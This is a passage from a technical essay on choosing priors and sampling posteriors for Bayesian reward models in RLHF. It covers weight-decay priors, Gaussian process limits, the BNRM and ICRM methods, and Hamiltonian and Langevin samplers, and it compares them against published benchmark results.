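where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use this equivalence to turn known facts about optimisation into statements about posteriors. It also works in the other direction: an engineer who has never thought about priors has one anyway, and can work out which.

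Training software usually averages the loss over the n comparisons, so a penalty coefficient c on the averaged loss corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(2nc). With 62,000 comparisons, about the size of UltraFeedback, a coefficient of 0.01 amounts to a prior standard deviation of about 0.03 per weight. Someone who doubles the dataset and leaves c alone has halved the prior variance, although nobody's expectations about human preferences have changed. (The match is exact only if the penalty is part of the loss. Some popular optimisers, such as AdamW, shrink the weights in a separate step.)

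A Gaussian prior affects a MAP estimate and a full posterior very differently. Its density is highest where all the weights are zero, and weight decay in MAP estimation pulls towards that point, but draws from the prior almost never land near it. With 4,800 weights of variance 1, the weight vector is about 69 long, and nearly all draws have lengths between 67 and 72. In *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Fortuin (2021) criticises the standard Gaussian because it looks uninformative but pushes the posterior onto a thin spherical shell that rarely reflects anything the designer knows.

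### Why the variance shrinks with width

The network's output utility is a sum of contributions from the units in the last hidden layer. Under the prior, these contributions have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add. With N units and a fixed variance per weight, the variance of the utility grows in proportion to N. A wider network's prior therefore assigns more probability to strong preferences, although the network's width is unrelated to people's preferences. Dividing the variance of each weight by N keeps the variance of the utility from growing with N.

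The problem grows with depth. For example, a network might have three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, with inputs scaled so that the sums entering the first layer have variance 1. If all later weights have variance 1, each further set of weights multiplies the variance by 500, because there are 1,000 units and the ReLU halves the mean square of each unit's input. The utility then has a standard deviation of about 11,000. If the later weights instead have variance 2/1,000, the standard deviation stays at 1. Ordinary training draws its random starting weights by the same rule, for much the same reason.

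### Setting the variance from the data

Width scaling leaves one overall constant free. MacKay's 1992 framework chooses it by maximising the evidence, now treated as a function of τ². If τ² is too small, the prior gives little probability to any function that fits people's choices. If it is too large, the prior spreads its probability over extreme functions that the choices contradict. The procedure is a loop:

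1. Train the network to the MAP estimate with the current τ².
2. Calculate the curvatures h_i of the negative log likelihood there, one for each principal direction in weight space.
3. Add up γ = Σ_i h_i / (h_i + 1/τ²), which counts the directions that the data determine.
4. Set τ² to ‖w‖²/γ, and repeat until it stops changing.

In the earlier example, people chose the answer that was both longer and more accurate in 88 of 100 comparisons. Those data determine only one of the two directions in weight space, the sum w₁ + w₂, so γ is about 0.98 and τ² converges to about 1.9, close to the 2 that the example assumed. The untested difference w₁ − w₂ then has a standard deviation of about 2. This figure is inferred from the size of the sum by assuming that all weights share one variance, so it is a reasonable guess only if length and accuracy matter to a similar degree.

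When the method is applied to a whole network, it also relies on the Laplace approximation, which estimates the evidence poorly when the posterior has flat valleys. Fortuin adds that a badly chosen prior can make the evidence meaningless, and using it to select models then leads to worse choices.

### Very wide networks become Gaussian processes

Neal showed what the simple prior implies when a network with one hidden layer grows without limit. The utility of any outcome is a sum of N independent contributions, each scaled down as N grows, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian. The same holds jointly for any finite list of outcomes, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. For weights and biases drawn from the prior, an activation function φ, and output weights and bias with (unscaled) variances s² and s_b², the kernel is

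k(x, x′) = s² · E[φ(w·x + b) φ(w·x′ + b)] + s_b²

Fortuin recounts that later work extended the result to deep, convolutional and attention networks. The shape of the prior on each weight no longer matters if the weights are independent and have finite variance.

For ReLU units without biases, and incoming weights of variance 1, the expectation has a formula that depends on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle θ between them:

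k(x, x′) = s² ‖x‖‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π)

The variance of the utility gap between outcomes x and x′ is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). If the outcome vectors have length 1, the gap's standard deviation is 0.83s when they are at right angles and 0.12s when they are 10 degrees apart. Without sampling any weights, a designer can therefore calculate how strongly the prior implies people will distinguish two outcomes.

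If people rate outcomes and the noise in their ratings is Gaussian, the posterior over utilities also has an exact formula, and the predicted utility of a new outcome is a weighted sum of the ratings. If people compare outcomes instead, the logistic factors lead to an integral with no exact formula, even in the wide limit. The posterior over utilities is easier to approximate in that limit, though, because it has a single peak, without the duplicated peaks that come from the layers.

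The drawback of the infinite-width limit is that it fixes the kernel. In the resulting Gaussian process, comparisons change the estimated utilities but not which answers count as similar, and learning this similarity from data was the main reason to prefer a neural network. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) point out that the limit lets the width grow while the dataset stays the same size, whereas real networks are seldom wide compared with the number of examples. They instead let both grow in proportion. In their approximate theory for fully connected networks, the data adjust the limiting kernel through at most one number per hidden layer. They compared the theory's predictions with samples from the posteriors of networks with 200 units per layer, trained on images of handwritten digits, and the test errors agreed closely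 (R² = 0.999). Discrepancies were larger when the network was deep and the dataset large. Most of this work uses squared error, so it is only suggestive for reward models.

### The case for keeping the simple prior

Kobialka and colleagues argue that independent Gaussian priors suit neural networks better than critics assume. These priors assign equal probability to weight settings that differ only by a swap of hidden units or a sign flip, as a prior about functions should. They do not assign equal probability to settings that differ only in how ReLU units are scaled, which is useful because it keeps an unbounded range of equivalent settings from being equally probable.

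Their analysis also explains why individual weights can look almost unchanged from the prior even when the data determine the function the network computes. Suppose a network computes u(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M)x and the data fix the total slope at β. Each weight then has mean 0, and its variance approaches the prior's τ² as M grows. The covariance between a_m and b_m is only β/M. The researchers found the same pattern when they drew 10 million samples from a network with four hidden layers. Individual weights in the middle layers closely matched the prior, but the weights as a group remained correlated in intricate ways.

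Sommer and Rügamer add that, in practice, several recent Bayesian networks with simple Gaussian priors have matched or beaten the best competing methods. They note that ordinary training also starts from independent random weights, and nobody treats this as a problem.

These arguments are good ones about fitting data, but for reward models the most relevant part of Kobialka and colleagues' analysis concerns weight directions that leave all the training outputs unchanged. In a local Gaussian approximation, the posterior covariance along these directions is exactly τ²I, the same as the prior covariance. Some of these directions change no outputs anywhere and are harmless. Others, like w₁ − w₂, change the utilities of answers unlike any in the training pairs. A benchmark whose test data resemble its training data will hardly reveal whether the prior variance in those directions was sensible.

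### How decisive a prior expects people to be

We can calculate what a prior variance implies about preferences. Suppose the utility gap between two answers is Gaussian under the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. We call a comparison near-certain if its Bradley–Terry probability is above 0.9 or below 0.1, which happens when the gap is larger than ln 9 (about 2.2) in either direction.

| Prior standard deviation of the gap | Near-certain comparisons | Close comparisons (0.4 to 0.6) | Chance that two people agree |
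|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 31% | 59% |
| 1.7 | 20% | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 46% | 11% | 77% |
| 10 | 83% | 3% | 92% |

A prior with a standard deviation of 10 amounts to a firm belief that people nearly always agree, even though it seems to allow for almost anything. The unscaled network's utility spread of 11,000 is much more extreme and implies that the outcome of practically every comparison is certain.

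The last column is also the probability that the model, after training on one person's choice between two answers, assigns to the next person making the same choice. With s = 10, this probability is 92%. This matters a good deal because most answers in a reward dataset appear in only one comparison.

Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, compares priors by what they predict before any results are observed. A uniform prior on the preference probability is a natural reference point. It corresponds to a logistic distribution on the utility gap and makes exactly 20% of comparisons near-certain, about the same share as a Gaussian with s = 1.7.

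Whelan sets four requirements for a prior used to rank sports teams. Relabelling the teams should not change it, and neither should swapping wins and losses. Its total probability should be finite. Adding a team that plays no games should not change the predictions for the other teams. Independent Gaussians on the utilities meet all four requirements. The Jeffreys prior, a standard recipe for an "objective" prior, fails the last one. Under it, the probability that one team beats another twice in a row rises from 37.5% to 39.2% when a third team that plays no games joins the league.

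A Gaussian process over chatbot answers meets three of these requirements but violates the first by design, because its kernel assigns similar utilities to similar answers. Otherwise, a comparison would provide no information about answers that nobody has compared.

For a finite network, the check takes a few lines of code and needs no new human judgements. The designer draws weights from the prior, scores some real pairs of answers, passes the score gaps through σ, and counts how many comparisons come out near-certain. A designer who knows from a pilot study that two annotators agree about three-quarters of the time would aim for a gap of roughly 3.

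Scaling the variance of the weights to the layer's width gives reward gaps of the right order of magnitude, but the share of near-certain comparisons also depends on how similar the answers are. Reward models usually add a new linear layer to a pretrained language model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) initializes this layer's d weights from a Gaussian with variance 1/(d + 1). Suppose this distribution is treated as a prior and each of the d features has a typical size of 1. If two answers have unrelated features, the gap between their rewards has a standard deviation of 1.4, and 12% of comparisons are near-certain. But two answers to the same question usually have much in common. If their features have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.45 and about one comparison in a million is near-certain.

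### Changing the shape, the fit or the centre

One alternative is to give each weight a heavy-tailed distribution, under which most weights are likely to be small and a few very large. About one weight in 1.7 million lies more than five standard deviations from zero under a Gaussian, compared with one in 1,200 under a Laplace distribution of the same variance (unrelated to the Laplace approximation). In a reward model, a few features may therefore dominate while most have little effect. Another alternative is a correlated prior, under which certain weights are likely to be similar, as neighbouring weights in an image filter usually are. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) recommends heavy tails for fully connected networks and correlated Gaussians for residual networks. Its experimental evidence is discussed below, with the dispute over the "cold posterior effect".

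Neither change deals directly with decisiveness. If the weights are independent and have finite variance, heavy tails lose their effect on the functions as the network widens, because the central limit theorem still applies. Only priors with infinite variance avoid this. Fortuin notes that they converge to α-stable processes instead, in which single units can still matter.

Another approach chooses the weight prior to approximate a desired prior over functions. The designer picks a Gaussian process with the desired behaviour, such as a typical gap of 1.7 and utilities that change smoothly with length. A program draws functions from that process and from the network's prior, evaluates both sets on the same sample of answers, and measures how far apart they are. It then adjusts the variances of the weight prior, layer by layer, to bring the sets closer. This happens before anyone compares answers.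 The network still learns its own features but starts from the designer's stated assumptions.

The target is the weak point because its kernel still needs a measure of similarity between essays. A neural network's feature space can provide one, but Fortuin remarks that choosing the network's parameters before seeing any data seems impossible. In practice, the features have to come from a trained network.

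That suggests the most direct alternative, a Gaussian centred on pretrained weights w₀ instead of on zero. The MAP penalty becomes λ‖w − w₀‖², which penalizes every departure from the pretrained model, so the weights stay near w₀ where the comparisons don't constrain them. Training a low-rank adapter with weight decay is already close to this, since the decay pulls the adapter towards zero and a zero adapter leaves the pretrained network unchanged. Sommer and Rügamer mention using a pretrained model as a prior, but set it aside as a separate problem from training a Bayesian network.

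The default preferences, those at the prior mean w₀, depend on which model supplies the initial weights. A language model has no reward output, so it needs a new final layer. If the prior centres that layer on zero, the default is that all answers are equally good, and the pretrained weights supply features without indicating which ones people value. If w₀ comes from an existing reward model, the default is a full set of preferences, including that model's mistakes. An isotropic Gaussian prior treats all weight changes of the same length as equally plausible, although one may leave every utility unchanged and another may reverse half of them.

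### A prior on non-negative factors

Two reward models from 2026 put their priors somewhere other than on the full set of weights. The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM), which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* introduces, describes each answer by 1,024 factors θ_k and gives each factor a weight Φ_k that is the same for all answers:

r = Σ_k θ_k Φ_k, with all θ_k ≥ 0 and Φ_k ≥ 0

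Both sets of variables have a Gamma(1, 1) prior, the exponential distribution with mean 1, so small values are the most probable. This reflects the idea that a good answer has a few identifiable merits. No factor can lower the reward, so a factor that detects harmful compliance can at worst have a weight of zero, and a harmful answer loses only because other answers earn more reward.

The posterior is intractable, so BNRM uses variational inference. For every answer, a language model outputs the shape κ and scale ℓ of a Weibull distribution for each factor. The program draws a random number v between 0 and 1 and sets θ = ℓ(−log(1 − v))^(1/κ). This formula is smooth in κ and ℓ, so gradient training can adjust both. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus η times the KL divergence, which measures how far the Weibull distributions are from their priors.

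On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 40,000 training comparisons, BNRM raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out comparisons and from 64.5% to 72.5% on the RewardBench test suite. InfoRM, a rival method that compresses the network's features to discard irrelevant ones, reached 71.6% and 71.2%. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on only 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. BNRM also reduced length bias. On pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. However, accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

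The benchmark gains from training language models against BNRM are smaller than the paper reports. It gives average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over two base models across eight benchmarks, but its individual scores give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Two-thirds of the 7.5 comes from a 39-point gain on one trivia test. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the BNRM-trained model in 51% of cases and the original in 31%, which is encouraging for such a small sample.

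On its own, the prior makes 97% of comparisons near-certain, because the gap between two answers' rewards is a sum of 1,024 terms, each with mean 0 and variance 4, and so has a standard deviation of 64. But training weights the prior by a coefficient η of only 0.00001. Because the loss is averaged over 40,000 comparisons, the correct coefficient under Bayes' rule is 0.000025 for the shared weights Φ, so that part of the prior has roughly the influence it should. For the factors θ of individual answers, the correct coefficient is 1, so η is 100,000 times too small. Making η ten times smaller still left accuracy on RewardBench at 72.7%. The gains therefore probably come more from the non-negative structure, and perhaps from the random draws during training, than from the Gamma distributions.

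### A prior on the preference probability

Hong and colleagues place no distribution over the weights. Their in-context reward model (ICRM) takes a few example comparisons along with the pair to be judged, so users can change its standards without retraining it. They instead place a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), on z, the probability that people prefer one answer in the pair to the other.

A Beta distribution is conjugate to yes-or-no answers, so updating it takes no integration. Starting from Beta(1, 1), eight votes for A and two for B give Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. Reward data seldom contain ten votes on the same pair, and the example comparisons concern other questions, so ICRM cannot rely on counting votes. Instead, the network outputs a utility u and a confidence score c for each answer. The mean of the Beta distribution is μ = σ(u_A − u_B), the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The two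 confidence scores determine the concentration τ, which acts like a number of votes and is unrelated to the τ² of the weight prior. The training loss falls as the observed choice becomes more probable, and it includes a penalty for KL divergence from the uniform prior. The penalty's coefficient is λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt.

For a single training pair, the best attainable values are

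μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ) and τ = 2 + N/λ

If λ/N is 1, this is Beta(2, 1), the correct posterior after one vote. The experiments mostly use λ = 0.1. With one example in the prompt, a single observed choice counts as ten votes and μ is 0.92. With eight examples, it counts as eighty votes and μ is 0.988. The model is therefore far more confident than Bayes' rule allows, by design, but less confident than under ordinary Bradley–Terry training, which can always lower the loss on a pair by widening the reward gap. Hong and colleagues overstate their theorem when they say it guarantees the prevention of over-optimisation. The theorem limits the gap only on pairs from the training data, and optimisation pushes a policy towards answers outside those pairs.

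The prior has a clear effect on the model's judgements. The researchers reversed a fraction of the examples in the prompt and measured how closely the share of reversed judgements matched that fraction. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the KL penalty and 0.10 with it. A version with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss had an average error of 0.26. Accuracy on RM-Bench, another test suite for reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as a conventional reward model's 70.2%. A small model trained on mathematics with ICRM as the reward scored 53.8% on the MATH-500 test, against 51.4% with the conventional reward model and 50.4% with a program that checks answers exactly.

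ICRM's weights have single fitted values, so it is not a Bayesian neural network. It learned to output its confidence as a Beta distribution for each pair of answers separately. It cannot represent uncertainty about whether people care about length or accuracy, which would affect its predictions for thousands of pairs at once. The examples in the prompt have to determine which standard it applies, and they can point it to any standard. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy.

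### Knowledge about human values

That flexibility follows from a property that nearly all these priors share. If the prior over a network's final layer is symmetric around zero, every setting of that layer's weights is as probable as the one with all the signs flipped, which reverses every preference. The prior probability that people prefer honest answers to dishonest ones is therefore exactly one half. This is true of independent Gaussians, of heavy-tailed and correlated priors centred on zero, of the Gaussian process limit and, by construction, of the uniform Beta distribution. BNRM rules out sign flips, but it gives the factors of all answers the same prior, so its starting probability is also one half. Whelan wanted this symmetry because a league table that favoured certain teams in advance would be unfair. That reason doesn't apply to human values, because people know some things about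 them before collecting comparisons.

These priors contain knowledge about the form of preferences: similar answers have similar utilities, people agree to a certain degree, and a few merits explain most choices. This knowledge is useful, but it doesn't identify those merits.

Priors are rarely centred on an existing model. Hong and colleagues provide some evidence that such models contain a lot of information about preferences. They had Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose chat model, judge the pairs in RM-Bench directly, and it scored 70.3%, as good as the reward models trained on comparisons. (Its developers had already tuned it to be a helpful assistant, so some of that information came from earlier feedback rather than from training on text.) One way to use this information is to write the utility as m(x) + f_w(x), where m is the existing model's score and f_w is a network with an ordinary zero-mean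 prior that learns corrections. In a Gaussian process, m is the mean function, which Fortuin observes can be almost any function, including a neural network. Hong and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, replacing the uniform Beta prior with the votes of several models or of simulated people.

Such a default has to be accurate or easy for data to override. Suppose the existing model's prediction for a pair becomes a Beta(18, 2) prior, which implies that 90% of people prefer A, when in truth 90% prefer B. It would take about 20 comparisons of that pair to lower the predicted share who prefer A to 50%. Most pairs in a reward dataset are compared only once, and a single choice of B lowers the prediction only from 90% to 86%.

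## The case for sampling the posterior of the whole network

Once a designer has chosen a prior, the posterior is fully defined. The designer can then replace it with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian around one trained network, or draw settings of the weights from the posterior itself and average their predictions. Neal chose sampling in the 1990s, when MacKay's Gaussian approximation was the obvious alternative. Sommer and Rügamer argue that the whole field should now do the same, and call sampling "the new future of Bayesian deep learning".

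Advocates of sampling argue that a Gaussian around one trained reward model contains only small variations on that model. If the trained model relies on length, but the comparisons are also consistent with a model that relies on accuracy, the Gaussian will probably miss the second model. Sampling doesn't require assuming a shape for the posterior, so the samples can include both. Sommer and Rügamer add that sampling no longer takes much more computation than training, and that sampled networks usually predict better than the alternatives.

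### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The simplest Markov chain Monte Carlo method proposes a small random change to the weights, then accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the posterior densities. This works poorly with many weights because the changes mostly undo one another. After 10,000 random steps, the chain is typically only about 100 step lengths from where it began.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes the chain keep going in one direction for a while. Four physicists introduced it in 1987, and Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, recounts that its use in statistics began with his own work on neural networks. Think of the weights as the position of a ball that rolls without friction over a landscape whose height is −log p(w | D), so that probable settings lie in the valleys. Each round has three steps:

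1. Draw a random momentum m, with one number per weight, from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the ball's path in many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each one adds (Δ/2)∇log p(w | D) to m, then adds Δm to w, then adds (Δ/2)∇log p(w | D) to m again, using the slope at the new position.
3. Compute the energy E = −log p(w | D) + ‖m‖²/2 at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)). Otherwise, keep the old weights and count them again.

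The unknown evidence cancels here too. Frictionless motion conserves energy, and *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) notes that every proposal would therefore be accepted if the simulation were exact. Rejections come from the finite step size. *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) points out that the acceptance probability can become very small with large steps and a long path.

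The earlier example with a single weight and a single comparison can be worked by hand. The slope of its log posterior is −w + σ(−w). Suppose the chain is at w = 0 and draws a momentum of 1. Three leapfrog steps of size 0.5 take it to w = 1.38 and reduce the momentum to 0.32. The energy rises from 1.19 to 1.23, so the chain accepts the move with probability 0.96. Sampling a deep network uses the same arithmetic, but computing each slope requires a pass through the whole dataset.

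### Sampling with small batches

Ordinary training avoids full passes over the data by estimating the slope from a small random batch. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, does the same for sampling. Like the Langevin update described earlier, each SGLD update moves a short way up the slope of the log posterior and adds random noise. But SGLD computes the likelihood's part of the slope from only B of the n comparisons and multiplies it by n/B.

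This introduces two errors. SGLD skips the accept-or-reject step, which would need the full dataset, and the random choice of batches adds noise beyond what is intended. Both errors shrink with the step size h. The intended noise has a standard deviation of √h, while the batch error is multiplied by h/2. If the estimated slope is typically off by 100, the batch error is half as large as the intended noise at h = 0.0001 and a twentieth as large at h = 0.000001. Welling and Teh therefore shrink h towards zero during the run. Many users keep it fixed and accept some permanent bias.

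The step size also needs careful tuning. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, made it shrink automatically where the slope is steep. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, their version still worked at average step sizes that made plain SGLD diverge. At ordinary step sizes, it reduced the test loss from 0.086 to 0.080 under a heavy-tailed prior but brought no improvement under a Gaussian one.

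A popular variant, stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC), adds momentum and friction to SGLD. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) show in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* how close all these samplers are to ordinary training. Setting the noise to zero turns the update into gradient descent. Adding the right amount of noise to each training run in an ensemble makes the runs parallel chains that sample the posterior, provided they run for long enough.

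### Starting from trained networks

A chain that starts from random weights can spend most of its time reaching a region that fits the data, so the current recipe uses an ordinary optimiser to get there first. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, give a typical example with ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million weights. They trained eight copies separately and started a chain from each. They discarded the first 5,000 steps of each chain, ran 10,000 more and kept every hundredth setting of the weights, so predictions average over 800 networks instead of eight.

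Their sampler, pSMILE, moves the weights at constant speed and uses the gradient only to change their direction. All of its randomness comes from the batches. Batch noise is much stronger for some weights than for others, which makes the chain settle into the wrong distribution. pSMILE reduces this bias by rescaling each weight according to a running estimate of its noise. It also monitors the energy, which should stay constant. It undoes any step whose energy error is above the 98th percentile of a distribution fitted to recent errors, and the results collapsed without this safeguard.

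For very small networks, the full-data version of the sampler is practical to run and provides a check. Sommer and colleagues ran a simpler version of pSMILE, without the energy safeguard, for the same number of passes through the data. On two regression tasks, it reached average log densities of 0.63 and 2.02 (higher is better), compared with 0.67 and 2.20 for the full-data sampler and 0.18 and 1.06 for SGHMC.

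Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the training before it. With older methods and software, it took 10 or 100 times as long.

### The 2021 reference study

Good predictions alone do not show that a method has sampled the right posterior. To find out what the right posterior predicts, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on modern networks, using the full dataset at every step and without trying to keep the method practical (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*). Their main test used a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5.

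The researchers had to choose how long each simulated trajectory should run. If the posterior were a round Gaussian with standard deviation α, a trajectory of duration πα/2 would complete a quarter of an oscillation and swap position and momentum, making the new weights independent of the old ones. They used this duration with the prior's standard deviation for α, since the prior largely sets the scale of individual weights in a big network. With a step size of Δ = 0.00001, one sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps. Larger steps would have needed less computation, but in a separate test, increasing the step size tenfold cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%.

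Three chains of 290 rounds each, with the first 50 of each discarded, took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training of the same network. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

The researchers then compared HMC with methods that need less computation. "Agreement" in the table is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. "Distance" is the total variation between their predicted probabilities, averaged over the images. For a reward model comparing two answers, it would be the gap between the preference probabilities predicted by the method and by HMC, so a distance of 0.1 would mean that they differ by ten percentage points on average.

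| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC with a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference, independent Gaussians | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

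The first row is the realistic upper limit, because even HMC chains differ somewhat from one another. The small-batch samplers come closest to it, though a non-Bayesian ensemble is nearly as close as SGLD. The variational method is further away than the ensemble, even though it is designed to approximate the posterior.

The study also gives reason for caution about seeking the exact posterior. When Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images with noise, blur and similar damage, HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, close to a single trained network's 71.0% and below the ensemble's 77.0% and SGLD's 78.8%. A likely reason is that posterior samples keep the prior's random values in any weight direction that the training images leave undetermined, whereas weight decay shrinks those weights towards zero. Damaged images can then cause the random values to affect predictions. This matters for reward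 models because optimising a language model against them pushes it towards answers unlike those that people compared.

HMC could still be useful there because it became less confident on unfamiliar inputs, though only slightly more so than the ensemble. The researchers scored how well each method's confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HMC scored 0.857 on one set of unfamiliar images and 0.881 on another. The ensemble scored 0.853 on both, and a method built for this task scored 0.882 and 0.991.

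### The newer results

Sommer and Rügamer collect results from larger networks to support their position. In the table, log density is the average logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct label, so values nearer zero are better.

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Rival method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log density | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
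| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette photographs | 22 million | Log density | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Loss (lower is better) | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned on science textbooks | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar text | 0.80 (single network) | 0.95 |
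| | | Loss on English | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The gains are mostly in the quality of the predicted probabilities, with little improvement in accuracy. For ResNet-18, the change in log density means that the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct label rises by about 4%. For the vision transformer, it rises by about 24%, which is substantial.

The ResNet-18 experiment compares 800 sampled networks with an ensemble of eight, so it doesn't show how an ensemble would do with the same amount of computation for predictions. It also gives little reason to prefer the newest sampler, pSMILE, which scored −0.260, marginally worse than the −0.258 of an older method, SGLD with a cyclical step size. Sommer and Rügamer report one comparison with matched computing budgets, on the airfoil regression task. A single chain with 1,000 samples did as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less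 time, but the networks had only three layers of 16 units.

The Llama 3 result seems most relevant to reward models, because these are also usually fine-tuned language models. Duffield and colleagues ran ten parallel chains over the last attention layer. They gave the model 100 scientific statements with the final word missing, in English and then in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. The detection score is the chance that a random Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a random English one.

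The 0.95 and the 0.80 are based on different measures of uncertainty. A single network gives only the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of its prediction. Several networks also give the epistemic part, which is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one reward model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both models had predicted 50%, the epistemic part would be zero.

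The score of 0.95 comes from the epistemic part of the uncertainty. On total uncertainty, the ten chains scored 0.90, which is the fair comparison with 0.80. A separate epistemic measure is an advantage, but any ensemble has one, and the experiment didn't include an ordinary ensemble. A single chain didn't improve epistemic uncertainty, so most of the benefit may have come from having ten separate copies and little from sampling the posterior. Sampling also worsened the fit to English, with the correct next token getting about 18% less probability than under ordinary fine-tuning.

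Another experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of the noise better. Duffield and colleagues lowered the noise in their parallel chains on a movie-review classifier with 2.7 million weights, which brought the chains closer to an ordinary ensemble, and the predictions got worse. This is direct evidence, though from a small network, that posterior noise can improve an ensemble's predictions.

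### Peaks, costs and missing guarantees

The HMC study suggests that it matters less than critics think if a chain seldom crosses from one peak of the posterior to another. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within each one. For some weights the chains clearly stayed in different regions, but for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, one chain covered nearly the same range as all three. This would be expected if many peaks represent the same function. But their chains took 70,000 steps per sample, and a short chain with small steps may explore much less.

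Sommer and Rügamer run many chains in parallel, each starting from a different trained network. This finds more peaks of the posterior but doesn't weight them correctly. Suppose five of eight training runs end in reward models that rely on length, and three in models that rely on accuracy. If no chain crosses between the two regions, the length-based models get five-eighths of the weight in the average because the optimiser reached them five times out of eight, whatever the posterior probability of each region. Sommer and Rügamer mention reweighting the samples as a way to improve predictions, and they concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network. They aim for a better approximation than competing methods offer.

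A more practical objection is the computation and storage that sampling requires. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from a single one, even when several processors share the work. That would be a problem in RLHF, where the reward model has to score every answer that the language model produces in training. Eight hundred copies of a reward model with 8 billion weights would also take up about 13 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sommer and Rügamer reply that disk space is cheap, that any organisation able to train a model of GPT-5's size can store several copies, and that researchers should learn to distil many samples into a few good ones. The point about storage is fair, but distillation is still mostly a research programme, as they acknowledge.

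The third objection is that the usual convergence proofs for Langevin samplers fail on degenerate posteriors, which have flat valleys. Hitchcock and Hoogland apply a weaker standard, testing only whether a sampler reproduces the shape of the posterior near one solution. They use deep linear networks, for which the correct learning coefficient is known. The most accurate of five samplers was a version of SGLD that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Theory is thus a poor guide to choosing a sampler, since Rajpal and colleagues warn that this kind of scaling leads to the wrong distribution unless one adds a correction that takes a lot of computation.

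Sommer and Rügamer tolerate such biases. They would also leave out HMC's accept-or-reject step in large networks, where it tends to reject nearly every proposal. They think bad starting points and too few samples cause larger errors than the step size does. This is plausible, but it means that the case for sampling depends on measured predictive performance, and therefore on which tasks people have tested.

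### Little evidence from reward models

The experiments in Sommer and Rügamer's table and in the 2021 study cover image and text classification, regression and sentence completion. None of them trains a reward model, uses pairwise comparisons as training data or optimises a language model against the trained network. They therefore don't show whether a sampled reward model would be harder to exploit than an ensemble.

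The method may carry over to reward models. Sommer and Rügamer call the benefits of sampling for open-ended text generation unclear, but expect it to help when a language model acts as a classifier. A reward model is close to a classifier, since it turns each pair of answers into one probability. The number of weights need not be an obstacle either, because low-rank adapters often have fewer than the 218 million in the Llama 3 experiment.

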